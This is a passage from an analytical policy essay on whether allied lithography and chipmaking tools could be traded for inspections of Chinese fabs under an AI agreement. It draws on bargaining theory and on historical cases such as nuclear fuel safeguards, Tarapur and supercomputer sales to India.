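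@lithos_graphein rejects the deadline. He writes that Nikon makes immersion machines as good as ASML's and still can't get them into advanced fabs, because a fab that has built its process around one company's scanners has little reason to change. He argues that no Chinese start-up will find customers as long as ASML may sell some immersion machines in China, so "time is Washington's friend". This may be true where fabs choose their own tools. But the House Select Committee on the CCP found that state-owned companies accounted for most of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, and Beijing already tells fabs to buy half their equipment at home. No government ever ordered TSMC to use Nikon's machines, but Beijing could order SMIC to use Aishengna's.

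The allies' lead in etching and deposition tools is already shrinking. Their lead in immersion machines could last until the early or mid-2030s, and in EUV until the late 2030s. Their bargaining power could fade several years sooner, once SMIC has even a mediocre Chinese scanner to fall back on.

#### Inspections and on-chip devices on the same calendar

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, in which Ansari guesses that the window closes between about 2032 and 2036, also estimates how long governments would need to put monitoring devices on AI chips. Leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the devices, and another 4 years would pass before enough chips carried them. Ansari takes these numbers from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues. If development started in January 2027:

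- Fastest case: 18 months of development ends in mid-2028, and 4 years of deployment in mid-2032.
- Slowest case: 4 years of development ends in early 2031, and 4 years of deployment in early 2035.

The devices would arrive at about the same time as Chinese immersion lithography machines for 7 nm chips. If a negotiator waited for the devices before proposing a deal, the offer of allied chipmaking tools might have lost much of its value by then.

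Physical inspection can start without that wait, but Ansari rates it as deployable now only in the form of periodic or surprise visits, which take a lot of labour and don't provide continuous monitoring of a fab. Ansari also cites work on AI auditing by Brundage and colleagues, which found that the strictest level, combining short-notice inspections with destructive hardware tests and constant monitoring, was not yet feasible. Under a first agreement, inspectors could count machines and wafers, but the more ambitious checks would have to come later.

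### Whether export controls speed up Chinese toolmaking

ASML's finance chief says a tighter ban would speed up the development of Chinese rivals, and the Hindustan Times agrees. ASML would lose billions in sales under such a ban, so it would probably make this argument whether or not it was true. If it is true, it matters to those who want to trade chipmaking tools for inspections, because every year the allies withhold tools shortens the period in which they have something to offer.

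Beijing wanted its own lithography machines long before the controls. SMEE began work in 2002 under a state research programme, and a second state project followed in 2008 after the first fell short. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* traces the priority to a national science plan that named lithography a strategic technology. The "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015 set EUV as a goal, four years before the Dutch barred its export. CNAS concludes that new restrictions wouldn't create this ambition, since China already has it, and that they would slow China by depriving it of equipment.

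But for years that ambition produced little, partly because Chinese fabs didn't want the machines. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate such a machine in their fabs". An ASML scanner gave a better yield and processed more wafers an hour, so a fab that could buy one had no commercial reason to help SMEE find the faults in its machines. Export controls gave the fabs that lost access to ASML scanners a reason to help.

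Huawei is the clearest case of the restrictions giving a Chinese company a reason to work on chipmaking, which it had previously paid others to do. One of China's most capable technology companies, it lost access to TSMC's factories in September 2020 and turned to supporting Chinese equipment makers. The toolmaker SiCarrier came out of Huawei in 2021, and its affiliate Yuliangsheng built the immersion prototype that SMIC began testing in 2025. Engineers from Yuliangsheng now work at Aishengna.

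Chinese toolmakers' financial results fit this story but don't prove it. Naura's revenue was 6 billion yuan in all of 2020 and 27 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The etching company AMEC grew by 37 percent in 2025. Their profit margins fell as Chinese suppliers undercut one another for orders that foreign companies used to fill. But some of Naura's growth would have happened without any controls, because the whole Chinese market was booming. The five allied toolmakers sold 66 percent more there in 2024 than in 2022.

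Differences between tools suggest that China's progress in replacing foreign ones depends more on how hard they are to build than on export controls. Controls can raise demand for Chinese tools, but they don't make the engineering easier. If controls were the main cause of substitution, China should have made the most progress where they are strictest. Yet Chinese companies have no share in EUV, which the allies have withheld completely since 2019. They have over 40 percent in etching and deposition, where foreign companies still sell billions of dollars' worth of tools to China.

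In the game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues, very strict controls backfire and lax ones leak technology, which implies that some intermediate level of restriction would slow a rival the most. The evidence from China doesn't show whether present policy is stricter or laxer than that. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee and supports a ban, thinks it is laxer. He told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would "inevitably use these machines to build its own industry", according to IO+. The EUV prototype, which contains salvaged ASML parts, gives his view some support.

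Lost sales could also slow the allies' research, which would shrink their lead over Chinese toolmakers. This risk currently looks small for ASML, which had sales of roughly €33 billion in 2025, about €9.5 billion of that from China. It forecasts sales of €43 billion to €45 billion for 2026. If a fifth of that comes from China, its sales elsewhere will have grown by more than €11 billion in one year, which is more than its total sales to China. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron rely more on Chinese customers and face the strongest Chinese competitors, so a ban would hurt research most where the allies' lead is already smallest.

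Relaxing the controls might not slow Beijing's programme. Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown, argues that Chinese leaders know the United States could cut them off again at any time, so they will keep paying for domestic alternatives even while they can buy foreign ones. Aishengna would therefore keep its subsidies if ASML were allowed to sell more, but it might lose its customers, since fabs that could buy better Dutch machines would again have little reason to test Chinese ones unless Beijing forced them to. A trade that included EUV machines could thus prolong the dependence it relies on, provided that inspectors could verify that the buyer was running the machines and hadn't taken them apart.

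## When tools can buy consent, and whether it lasts

A government deciding whether to admit foreign inspectors to its chip factories has to weigh what it would gain against what it would give away. A simple inequality captures much of the dispute. The state accepts inspection in a given year if

q × B + R ≥ C

B is the yearly value of access to allied tools beyond what the state's own substitutes can do, and q is the probability that the allies keep their promise to supply them. R is the value of being able to inspect the rival in return, and C is the loss of secrecy and sovereignty from being inspected.

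Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the numbers are only illustrative. Suppose B = 10, q = 0.5, R = 2 and C = 6. The left side is 7, which is more than C, so the state accepts inspections. Once its own tools are as good as the foreign ones, B falls to zero, the left side falls to 2, and the state ends the inspections.

The state would leave long before that. The tools have to cover the gap of 4 between C and R, so if the state discounts the promise by half, B must be at least 8. Substitutes that removed a little over a fifth of the tools' value would end the agreement. If the state were 90 percent sure of the promise, it would stay until B fell below 4.4. Solving the assurance problem that Pauly describes would therefore make an agreement last longer, as well as making it easier to reach.

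Reciprocity matters just as much in this example. If the United States refused to admit Chinese inspectors, R would be zero, and China would refuse even at the start (5 against 6).

Governments can also negotiate how much the inspectors see, so the state need not choose between full inspections and none. When B has fallen to 6, the state no longer tolerates inspections with a burden of 6, but it would accept a lighter version with a burden of 5. With B at zero, it would still accept a burden of 2, perhaps a yearly count of machines with no access to the production line. Consent might therefore shrink gradually, with visits becoming rarer and more rooms off limits.

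### The dilemma for proponents

If a state values inspecting its rival's fabs at least as much as it minds opening its own, it would agree to mutual inspections even if the allies offered no tools. If it values those inspections less, the tools make up the difference, but the state has no reason to stay in the agreement once it can build its own tools.

The logic is sound as long as R and C never change. If they do change, even temporary consent has some value. Inspectors who spent three years in China's fabs would leave with a count of the machines there, which would go out of date only as fast as China added new ones. If China expelled the inspectors, other governments would also have warning that something was about to change. Whether these benefits justify the deal depends on what the allies had handed over by then.

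Tools can also be useful where R exceeds C in the long run. Suppose C is 6 in the first year, when outsiders see everything for the first time, and 3 a year afterwards, while R is 4 throughout. The state loses 2 in the first year and gains 1 in each later year, so it breaks even at the end of the third. A patient government would sign without any inducement. One that expected the next American president to withdraw from the deal within two years would not, but a small supply of tools could cover its early loss.

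### How inspections might outlast the tools

Proponents can answer the dilemma by arguing that years of inspection would change R and C. If R rose to 4 and C fell to 3, the state would stay even if B were zero.

The change would have to come quickly enough. In the table below, B falls from 10 to zero in equal steps over ten years, and q stays at 0.5. The last two columns give benefits minus costs if R and C take ten or twenty years to reach their new values.

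| Years since the deal | B | Surplus if R and C take 10 years | Surplus if R and C take 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 16 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the faster change, the state always has a reason to stay, but with the slower one, it wants to leave after the fourth year and would not want to return until the sixteenth. So the deadline for a deal falls well before the end of the monopoly. If a deal were signed in 2028, the allied advantage might last about five more years in immersion machines and about ten in EUV.

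A trusted baseline is the most plausible reason for C to fall. Once both sides accept a full count of tools and fabs, inspectors only have to check what has changed, which takes fewer people and less access. Barnett suggests that satellite images, analysis of power infrastructure and supply-chain records could partly replace physical inspection of sensitive sites, and these methods are more useful when inspectors already know what should be there. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a similar decline in inspections at data centres. Inspectors would start with continuous physical access to the AI chips, and tamper-resistant devices on the chips would later allow fewer inspections.

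Established procedures should also help inspections last. A fab has to train escorts, decide which screens to cover and agree on how inspectors may handle wafers, but it does most of this work only once. Continuing is therefore easier than starting was. But that ease gives the state no positive reason to continue, so it can't sustain an agreement in which R is close to zero.

But C could also rise. Inspectors entering a Chinese fab today would mostly see foreign machines, whose designs the allies already know. In ten years they might see Chinese scanners, and Beijing would have more to hide from the countries whose companies compete with its toolmakers. Substitution would then weaken consent by giving China more secrets to protect, as well as by reducing the value of foreign tools.

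R could also fall. Fab inspections reassure a government only if the rival needs those fabs to build dangerous AI. If developers learn to train powerful systems on fewer chips, or if a third country catches up, counting the rival's chip production becomes a weaker way to measure the danger. Barnett's table of how governments could lose control marks eight developments that might cause or worsen a refusal of verification, including better ways to fool on-chip monitors and geopolitical change. Most could happen during the ten years in which inspections were supposed to build trust.

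Fear of the rival's AI works in the other direction. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that states' inability to make binding promises adds to a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one of them approaches superintelligence. If leaders came to share that worry, they would value a reliable way to check on each other at far more than 2 or 4, but the tools would have had little to do with that increase.

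### Bargains undone by shifting power

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that because war is costly, some peaceful settlement should always leave both sides better off than fighting. One reason states fail to reach it is that a rising state can't credibly promise to keep its demands modest once it is stronger.

In Fearon's model, a rising state has a low chance of winning a war now and a higher chance from the next period onwards. Once it is stronger, it will demand as much as the declining state would accept rather than fight. The declining state can foresee this, and if even total concessions today would be worth less to it than what it stands to lose later, it attacks while it still has the advantage. It does so even if it doesn't fear being attacked, because it dreads "the peace it will have to accept" once the rising state is stronger.

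Both sides in this model know each other's intentions, so better communication would not solve the problem. Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. Its leaders might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to calm Austria and Germany, but both sides knew that a stronger Russia would have an incentive to press harder.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus from one period to the next. The surplus is what there is to divide minus what each side could secure alone. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake and both states care a great deal about the future, they will fight when the rising state's chance of winning is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points. Smaller or slower shifts leave room for a settlement.

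The same mechanism can apply to chip inspections, although none of the proposals involves a war over lithography machines. It requires only that one side can secure a benefit alone, at some loss, before its position weakens, and the allies could do this by withholding their chipmaking tools. Powell also finds the mechanism in coups, civil wars and the ways politicians protect policies from their successors.

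For example, suppose, as in the acceptance model, that B falls by one a year, from 10 in the first year to 1 in the tenth, and that China is 80 percent sure of the promise. A year of inspections is worth 3 to the allies, and a year of denial is worth 2.

- If both sides could bind themselves for ten years, the allies would gain 30 from the trade, against 20 from denial. China would come out 4 ahead of having no deal.
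- If China can leave whenever it likes, it stays for six years, until B drops below 5. The allies gain only 18, so they choose denial.

Both sides would prefer the ten-year deal, but they don't get it because China can't commit to the last four years. Egan and Nie's case for locking in the allied advantage while it exists fits this logic, although they don't put it that way. The conclusion depends on the numbers. If China trusted the promise completely, it would stay for a seventh year, and the allies would gain 21 from the trade, slightly more than from denial.

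Fearon also describes how a rising state can sometimes reassure its rival by giving up part of its new strength, as European powers did when they let others make compensating gains. China could do the equivalent by limiting its own toolmaking, so that B stopped falling. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes close to this by giving both governments a vote on tool sales. But Beijing has wanted its own lithography industry for decades, and would probably consider limiting it a larger concession than accepting inspections.

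The other obstacle Fearon identifies is private information. The allies do not know how good China's substitutes are or how much Beijing minds inspections, and they can't find out by asking, because Chinese negotiators would get better terms by saying that their own scanners were nearly ready and inspections were intolerable, whether or not either was true. If the allies offered only the minimum they thought necessary, they would risk a refusal.

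Fearon argues that a statement becomes informative when the speaker has to give something up to make it. The unofficial rule that Chinese fabs buy half their new equipment at home fits this description, because some fabs must accept worse machines. The rule suggests that Beijing values foreign tools less than their technical advantage implies, though Beijing also has ordinary commercial reasons to support its toolmakers. China could make a more convincing case by letting foreign engineers test its scanners, but that would show its rivals which parts to restrict next. Japan had a similar problem before its 1904 war with Russia, because it could not prove how strong its army was without revealing how it planned to win.

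### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described a peaceful version of the same problem, between multinational companies and the governments of the countries where they invested, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) gives a clear account of it. A mining company can choose among several countries and has skills that the host lacks, so it gets generous terms. Once the mine is dug, the company can't move it. Local firms learn the business, the host needs the company less, and the government raises taxes or seizes the property. Vernon called this an "obsolescing bargain", and the wave of nationalisations in the early 1970s seemed to confirm it.

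In a trade of tools for inspections, the allies would be in the company's position and China in the host's. The allies would get their best terms before delivery, because afterwards the machines would be in Chinese fabs and Chinese engineers would be learning from them.

Manufacturing companies fared much better than miners. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found no built-in tendency for their bargains to obsolesce. Power could shift to the host where technology was mature, but where technology kept changing, the bargain obsolesced very slowly and the company's position could even improve. Vernon had noted that companies recovered their advantage when an industry's technology became more demanding. Oil companies regained some bargaining power once drilling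 moved into deep water.

This is encouraging for proponents, because lithography is very far from a mature technology. B measures the lead of foreign tools over Chinese ones, so it depends on ASML's progress as well as China's. If ASML improved its machines as fast as Chinese companies improved theirs, B might hardly fall. But the lead would give China a reason to accept inspections only if the allies kept offering it the newer machines, and Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead rules that out.

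Kobrin's evidence also comes mostly from hosts far weaker than China, and he measured bargaining success by the share of the subsidiary that the foreign company still owned. A government that lets a carmaker keep 80 percent of its local factory has conceded much less than one that lets a rival state's inspectors into its chip plants.

Some companies protected themselves through local allies. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, Kennecott, which had built alliances at home and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got nothing. Eden and colleagues report that foreign carmakers in Mexico also became stronger after tying themselves to local suppliers and dealers. Chinese fabs that relied on ASML might similarly lobby Beijing to keep the inspectors, although many fabs are state-owned and would find it hard to insist.

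#### Penalties for leaving

Sauvant and Wells (2021) argue in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* that international investment agreements now protect companies from governments that want to renegotiate. They advise governments to get the original contract right and include terms for future events.

An inspection agreement could likewise attach a penalty to withdrawal. In the model, with B at zero and R and C still at 2 and 6, a penalty worth 4 a year would keep the state in the agreement. The penalty would have to be something other than the loss of tools, because by then losing them would not hurt the state. The draft agreement mentions economic sanctions as a way to make reluctant countries join, and these could also punish a country for leaving. Barnett says that in extreme cases states might have to use military force against AI development. He expects that leaders who were frightened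 enough to restrain their own AI would also be frightened enough to act.

A company seeking compensation can go to an arbitration tribunal, but no tribunal could make China readmit inspectors, and China can retaliate against sanctions. A penalty for leaving also makes the agreement harder to sign. If the allies stopped delivering tools, a state facing a large penalty would have to keep accepting inspections and get nothing in return. The agreement would need to waive the penalty whenever the allies broke their side of the deal, and negotiators would have to settle who decides whether they had.

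### Payment that helps the buyer leave

A lithography machine keeps printing wafers after the inspectors have gone, and Chinese engineers can study it before then, so supplying the machines makes it easier for China to leave the agreement. This effect is missing from the model so far, where tools are a yearly benefit that ends when the seller withdraws them.

Fearon treats land the same way, because territory is both what states bargain over and a source of military strength. Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands in 1939 partly because it believed he would use them to press for more. In a 1996 draft paper, *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon found that such concessions need not lead to war. If each small transfer changes the balance of power only slightly, the two sides can always find a next step that both prefer to fighting. The stronger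 side takes a little more each time, which Schelling called "salami tactics". Where territory strongly affects military odds, this can continue until the weaker state has almost nothing left.

A state may prefer to fight rather than give up something that would suddenly change the balance of power, such as a mountain pass or a river crossing. In Fearon's version, even a small jump could be enough. Powell showed that this result depended on how Fearon counted the costs of war, and that under a more natural assumption only a fairly large jump would guarantee a breakdown.

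So an incentive is safer if the allies can provide it in small amounts and if little of it remains useful after they stop providing it. Finished chips, servicing and new machines differ a lot in both respects.

| Payment | What the buyer keeps after expelling inspectors | Effect on its ability to do without the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Chips already delivered, for a few years | Little direct gain in chipmaking |
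| Servicing of installed machines | Machines in good repair, for months or years | Some maintenance skill |
| New machines | Nearly all the new capacity, possibly for decades | More chip production and designs to study |

A supply cutoff depletes a country's stock of chips much faster than its stock of chipmaking machines. Suppose a country buys the same number of chips each year and replaces them after four years. If deliveries stop, it loses a quarter of its original stock each year and has none left after four. If it had bought machines that last twenty years at the same steady rate, it would still have 80 percent of them by then.

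Chips are therefore the easiest incentive to take back, as Belfield's proposal assumes. They also immediately give the buyer computing power, which an AI agreement is meant to control. To limit this, the draft agreement would ban concentrations of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If the seller rented out computing power instead, it could switch off access, leaving the buyer with even less. Barnett already recommends cloud access over direct sales to small buyers, because it keeps chips in a few large data centres. But Beijing has been restricting imports of American chips, so it may not want them, or rented access to them, enough to open a fab to inspectors.

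The allies can offer servicing in smaller steps than any other concession, because they can approve one visit or one spare part at a time. Servicing adds little to what China can already produce. How much pressure it gives the allies depends on how fast machines decline without it, and CNAS and Khan disagree about that. ASML already does basic maintenance in China without any inspections in return, so the allies would have to threaten to stop it, or stop it under a law such as the MATCH Act, before they could offer it in exchange for inspections.

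New machines are probably what China wants most, and they are the hardest concession to reverse. Additional immersion machines would at least arrive in small steps, since China already has about 340 and ten more would add only 3 percent. The first EUV machines would be more like Fearon's mountain pass, since they would let Chinese fabs make chips they can now make only at great expense, if at all.

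If the allies serviced machines only while inspectors had access, EUV machines would give them more leverage than immersion machines in the first years, because China has few engineers who could keep EUV machines working. That leverage would weaken as Chinese engineers learned the work.

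## Past inspection agreements with and without a supply monopoly

Governments have traded scarce technology for inspections before. From the mid-1950s to the mid-1970s, the United States was the only large seller of enriched uranium outside the communist bloc, and it made customers accept checks on what they did with the fuel. In the 1980s, it and Japan, its only serious competitor, put similar conditions on supercomputers. Rival powers have also admitted inspectors when neither was selling the other anything.

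| Case | What the stronger side held | What it asked for | Answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The only atomic bombs | International control of all atomic industry | Soviet refusal | Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Tarapur, from 1963 | Reactors, fuel and a cheap loan | Inspection of one plant, and from 1978 of every Indian nuclear site | India accepted only the first | New suppliers, same inspections |
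| Crays for India, from 1986 | The fastest computers, with Japan | Control over users and programs | One guarded machine, then a failed sale | India's own PARAM |
| INF and START | Nothing the other side needed to buy | Mutual inspection | Both sides agreed | Years of inspections, then political collapse |
| Iran, 2015 | Access to oil buyers and banks | Nuclear limits and inspection | Iran accepted | American withdrawal in 2018 |

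### Inspections as a condition of buying American uranium

Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to a few percent for most power reactors, or to about 90 percent for bombs. A power station replaces part of its fuel every year or two, so a country that bought an American reactor had to keep buying enriched uranium. If the seller stopped deliveries, the buyer would soon run short of fuel, whereas stopping deliveries of lithography machines would not affect a buyer as quickly.

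The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the US government export nuclear goods only under an "agreement for cooperation", in which the buyer promised to use them peacefully and let inspectors check. The IAEA, founded in 1957, gradually took over most of the checks, which became known as safeguards. Its inspectors compared the operator's records with the fuel on site, and used seals and cameras to detect removals between visits. These early safeguards covered only what other countries had supplied and the plutonium that a reactor made from it, so a country could keep inspectors out of anything it had built alone.

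America's allies did more than its adversaries to end its dominance in uranium enrichment. The first challenge came from the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the isotopes and uses far less electricity than the American plants did. Records published by the National Security Archive show that in 1960 the US secretary of state and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission tried to persuade West European governments to keep their centrifuge research secret and control its export. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands continued their research. In 1970 they agreed to pool it, and a year later their companies founded Urenco to sell enrichment, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. France and several partners started a second European venture, Eurodif, in 1973. The Soviet Union also began selling enrichment to Western Europe.

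The United States hastened the end of its own supply monopoly. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, with its plants fully booked, stopped taking new orders for uranium enrichment, and foreign utilities learned that they could not count on it. *Whack-A-Mole* (Sarkar 2018) describes how Presidents Ford and Carter then pressed France and West Germany to be stricter about nuclear exports to countries such as Pakistan and Brazil, with only partial success.

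Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in 1978, when much of this competition already existed. Under its stricter terms, a country without nuclear weapons could buy American reactors and fuel only if it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear sites, including those it had built itself. Existing customers had about two years to comply. The act also required the president to renegotiate older agreements so that buyers would need American consent to extract plutonium from spent fuel.

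American conditions on nuclear exports had mixed results. India refused them. South Africa obtained fuel from Europe for its first nuclear power station. Argentina, having lost American fuel for its research reactors, announced in 1983 that it had secretly built an enrichment plant. The European Community was too important a customer for Washington to cut off. It put off renegotiation until the 1990s, and presidents waived the requirement to renegotiate year after year. But competing suppliers eventually adopted and enforced the American rule that buyers accept safeguards on all their nuclear sites. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members are exporting states, made this a condition of major sales in 1992, after the United States had lost its monopoly.

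That took fourteen years and came after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme had frightened suppliers. A similar suppliers' group for lithography would be much easier to form today because it would need only the Netherlands and Japan. But it would do nothing about Chinese toolmakers, which are the buyer's own suppliers rather than exporters the allies need to persuade.

### Tarapur

In 1963, India bought its first nuclear power station, at Tarapur, from the United States, which promised to supply enriched uranium until 1993. *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion* reports that India turned down a French offer of reactors without safeguards because the American offer came with a favourable loan from the Export-Import Bank. The loan, as well as the fuel monopoly, therefore helped secure India's first consent to inspections.

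In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a different reactor, CIRUS. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States had supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India had promised both countries to use it peacefully, but nobody inspected it, as the Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb* recounts. India called the explosion peaceful. The inspected plant had done what it was meant to do.

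American fuel for Tarapur arrived erratically after the test. When the 1978 act required safeguards on all Indian sites, India replied that the United States was rewriting a contract it had already signed. India also objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which asks most states to renounce nuclear weapons but lets five keep theirs. President Carter approved one more shipment in 1980 over the objections of the US nuclear regulator, and the Senate allowed it by two votes. Supplies stopped in 1981.

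India could still threaten to remove safeguards from Tarapur's spent fuel. Business India (1993) reported the Indian view that, if the Americans broke the contract, India could do this, extract the plutonium and use it however it liked. The United States avoided this confrontation by letting France take over as supplier for ten years, and the safeguards stayed in place. IDSA's *The Franco-Indian Quest for an Independent Nuclear Policy, 1950–1974* dates the change to 1983. Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) says French supplies began in 1977, but that conflicts with the other accounts and with the American shipment of 1980.

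France eventually made the same demand as the United States. It warned India that it would send no fuel after 1993 unless India opened all its nuclear facilities to international inspection, according to a news report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education. Some Indian officials told Down To Earth that this was a ploy to make India sign the treaty. India refused again. Its engineers prepared to run Tarapur on a mixture of uranium and recycled plutonium because India could not enrich enough uranium itself. China sold India fuel in 1995, and Russia did so from 2001, both for use under safeguards.

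The cut-off put limited pressure on India because Tarapur was its only power station that needed enriched uranium. India had designed the rest of its programme around reactors that burn natural uranium, partly to avoid such dependence. It also accepted losses to keep inspectors out of those plants. The Wisconsin Project reports that India left a finished reactor at Madras idle for two years in the early 1980s because importing heavy water would have meant restricting the reactor to peaceful use.

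India struck a larger bargain in 2008. It was short of natural uranium, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to exempt it from the rule on inspecting every site. In return, India put 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA safeguards and left the other eight outside them. According to *Nuclear treaty benefits start to flow*, a blog post by the consultancy Amritt, by the spring of 2010 French and Russian fuel had the two Tarapur reactors running at 90 and 99 percent of capacity, and an older reactor in Rajasthan at 97 percent. Indian officials evidently still remember 1981, and the country's safeguards agreement mentions a right to take undefined "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stops.

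India's history gives proponents of trading tools for inspections a good deal of support. India accepted inspectors in return for supply in 1963 and again in 2008. Inspections at Tarapur also continued for decades after the American monopoly ended. The acceptance model in the previous section would predict an end to inspections if the only alternative to American fuel came without conditions, but the replacement suppliers also asked for inspections.

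China's position would change once it could make its own scanners, since a Chinese toolmaker would not insist on foreign inspectors. India's home-built reactors are the better comparison for that period. They stayed closed to inspectors until India ran short of uranium, and eight stayed closed even then. The Indian record also suggests that Beijing would more readily admit inspectors to the fabs that received allied tools than to all its fabs. An agreement limited to those fabs would have the CIRUS problem, since a fab outside it could make the chips that mattered.

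### Centrifuges that a country can build by itself

R. Scott Kemp of MIT argues that supply controls on enrichment stopped being a serious barrier long ago. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined centrifuge development in twenty countries and drew on previously secret American and British studies. He concluded that nearly every state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Fourteen countries had done it "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to a passage quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014).

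One of the American studies was an experiment in which the Atomic Energy Commission paid the Union Carbide Nuclear Company to find out how hard a centrifuge was to build. A second National Security Archive collection, citing Kemp, records that a team of no more than 15 people made all the components in-house and had a working set of linked centrifuges within 15 months. The team worked in one of the world's most advanced economies, so the result is weaker evidence of what poorer countries could have done in 1960. Kemp argues that the centrifuge stayed the same while other countries' workshops improved. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology had once been a barrier, but that the barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. The remaining difficulty was running a research programme competently, which Libya and possibly Iraq failed to do.

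This history is not a reliable forecast for lithography. Urenco's early centrifuges did at most one unit of separation work a year, and by 2004 its best machines were approaching 100. But a government that wanted a bomb could ignore that progress and install a hundred times as many crude machines, because its bomb would work just as well even if a rival enriched uranium more cheaply. Whether the same approach could work for AI chips depends on China's aim. If China wants to match the American industry, its toolmakers have to try to catch up with ASML. If it wants only enough computing power to train one dangerous system, a large number of mediocre scanners might do, and Kemp's history becomes more relevant.

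Even then, building a centrifuge is very different from building an EUV machine. Fifteen people could not build an EUV machine in 15 months, and Chinese companies have been working on ordinary lithography since 2002. Kemp also stresses that a centrifuge plant is extremely hard to detect, while a leading-edge fab is not.

Kemp's history also shows that most countries that learned to enrich uranium never built weapons, which supports neither denial nor a trade. Kemp told MIT News that these countries valued good relations with the United States and others, and that many saw renouncing weapons as part of being a responsible state. He therefore wants governments to focus more on why states seek weapons and less on keeping technology from them. For chips, this would mean giving Beijing a reason to want mutual limits on AI, and that reason would still matter after the tools stopped being scarce.

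### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

Supply pressure may look weaker than it is, because successful threats are hard to observe. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that American sanctions have mostly failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but have deterred other countries from starting them. Leaders who depend heavily on the United States expect to be punished, so they do not start. Those who start anyway tend to run inward-looking states with little to lose from sanctions. A study that counts only imposed sanctions therefore covers the cases where sanctions were least likely to work.

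Miller tested this on countries from 1950 to 2000 and dated the change to the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, almost a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have begun since. Other things also changed in those years, including the number of countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Miller's thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), attributes most of the decline to the threat of sanctions.

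Some programmes did stop after they had started. South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium in 1976, under American pressure, and Taiwan abandoned similar work in stages. Both relied on the United States for reactor fuel or finance and also for defence, and a country can replace a uranium supplier more easily than a protector. The thesis concludes that a credible threat can halt a programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

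China meets neither condition. It does not depend on the United States for its security, and after years of export controls it is very unlikely to be underestimating the risk of more. Its toolmaking programme is also well under way, and Miller finds that sanctions usually fail against programmes at that stage. His theory applies better to third countries. If India or South Korea considered building a full set of chipmaking tools outside any agreement, the prospect of losing allied parts might deter them.

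### Supercomputers for India

The United States and Japan made nearly all the world's supercomputers in the 1980s. They agreed in 1984 to coordinate sales to other countries, and revised the arrangement in 1986, 1990 and 1994. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, calls the arrangement the first multilateral attempt to control supercomputer exports for non-proliferation purposes. Weapons designers could use the machines to simulate nuclear explosions, though they also needed data from real tests.

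India wanted at least two supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. After a year of deadlock, it reached a tentative deal with the United States in December 1986. India had objected that letting Americans operate the machine and inspect it without warning would infringe its sovereignty, and Washington had reportedly dropped both demands, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. India had also shown interest in a Japanese model, which made Washington's agreement with Tokyo important, but American officials were already complaining that the Japanese were not keeping to it.

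The final bargain reduced both what India bought and what it conceded. In October 1987 India settled for a one-processor Cray XMP-14 instead of the two-processor XMP-24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. India was the first developing country to get permission to buy such a computer. A minister told India's upper house that the government had signed the contract on 5 May 1988 (Rajya Sabha, 1988).

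The machine went to the national weather forecasting centre in Delhi with more supervision than the 1986 reports had suggested. An Indian account in Geospatial World describes an American-appointed gatekeeper who watched who came in and what they ran, which stopped India's space agency from using the machine to process radar images. Stuart Auerbach's 1993 report on the sales, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), cites an Indian newspaper story that the centre turned away scientists who wanted to do urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and missiles. By these accounts the safeguards worked, though they only had to cover one computer in one building.

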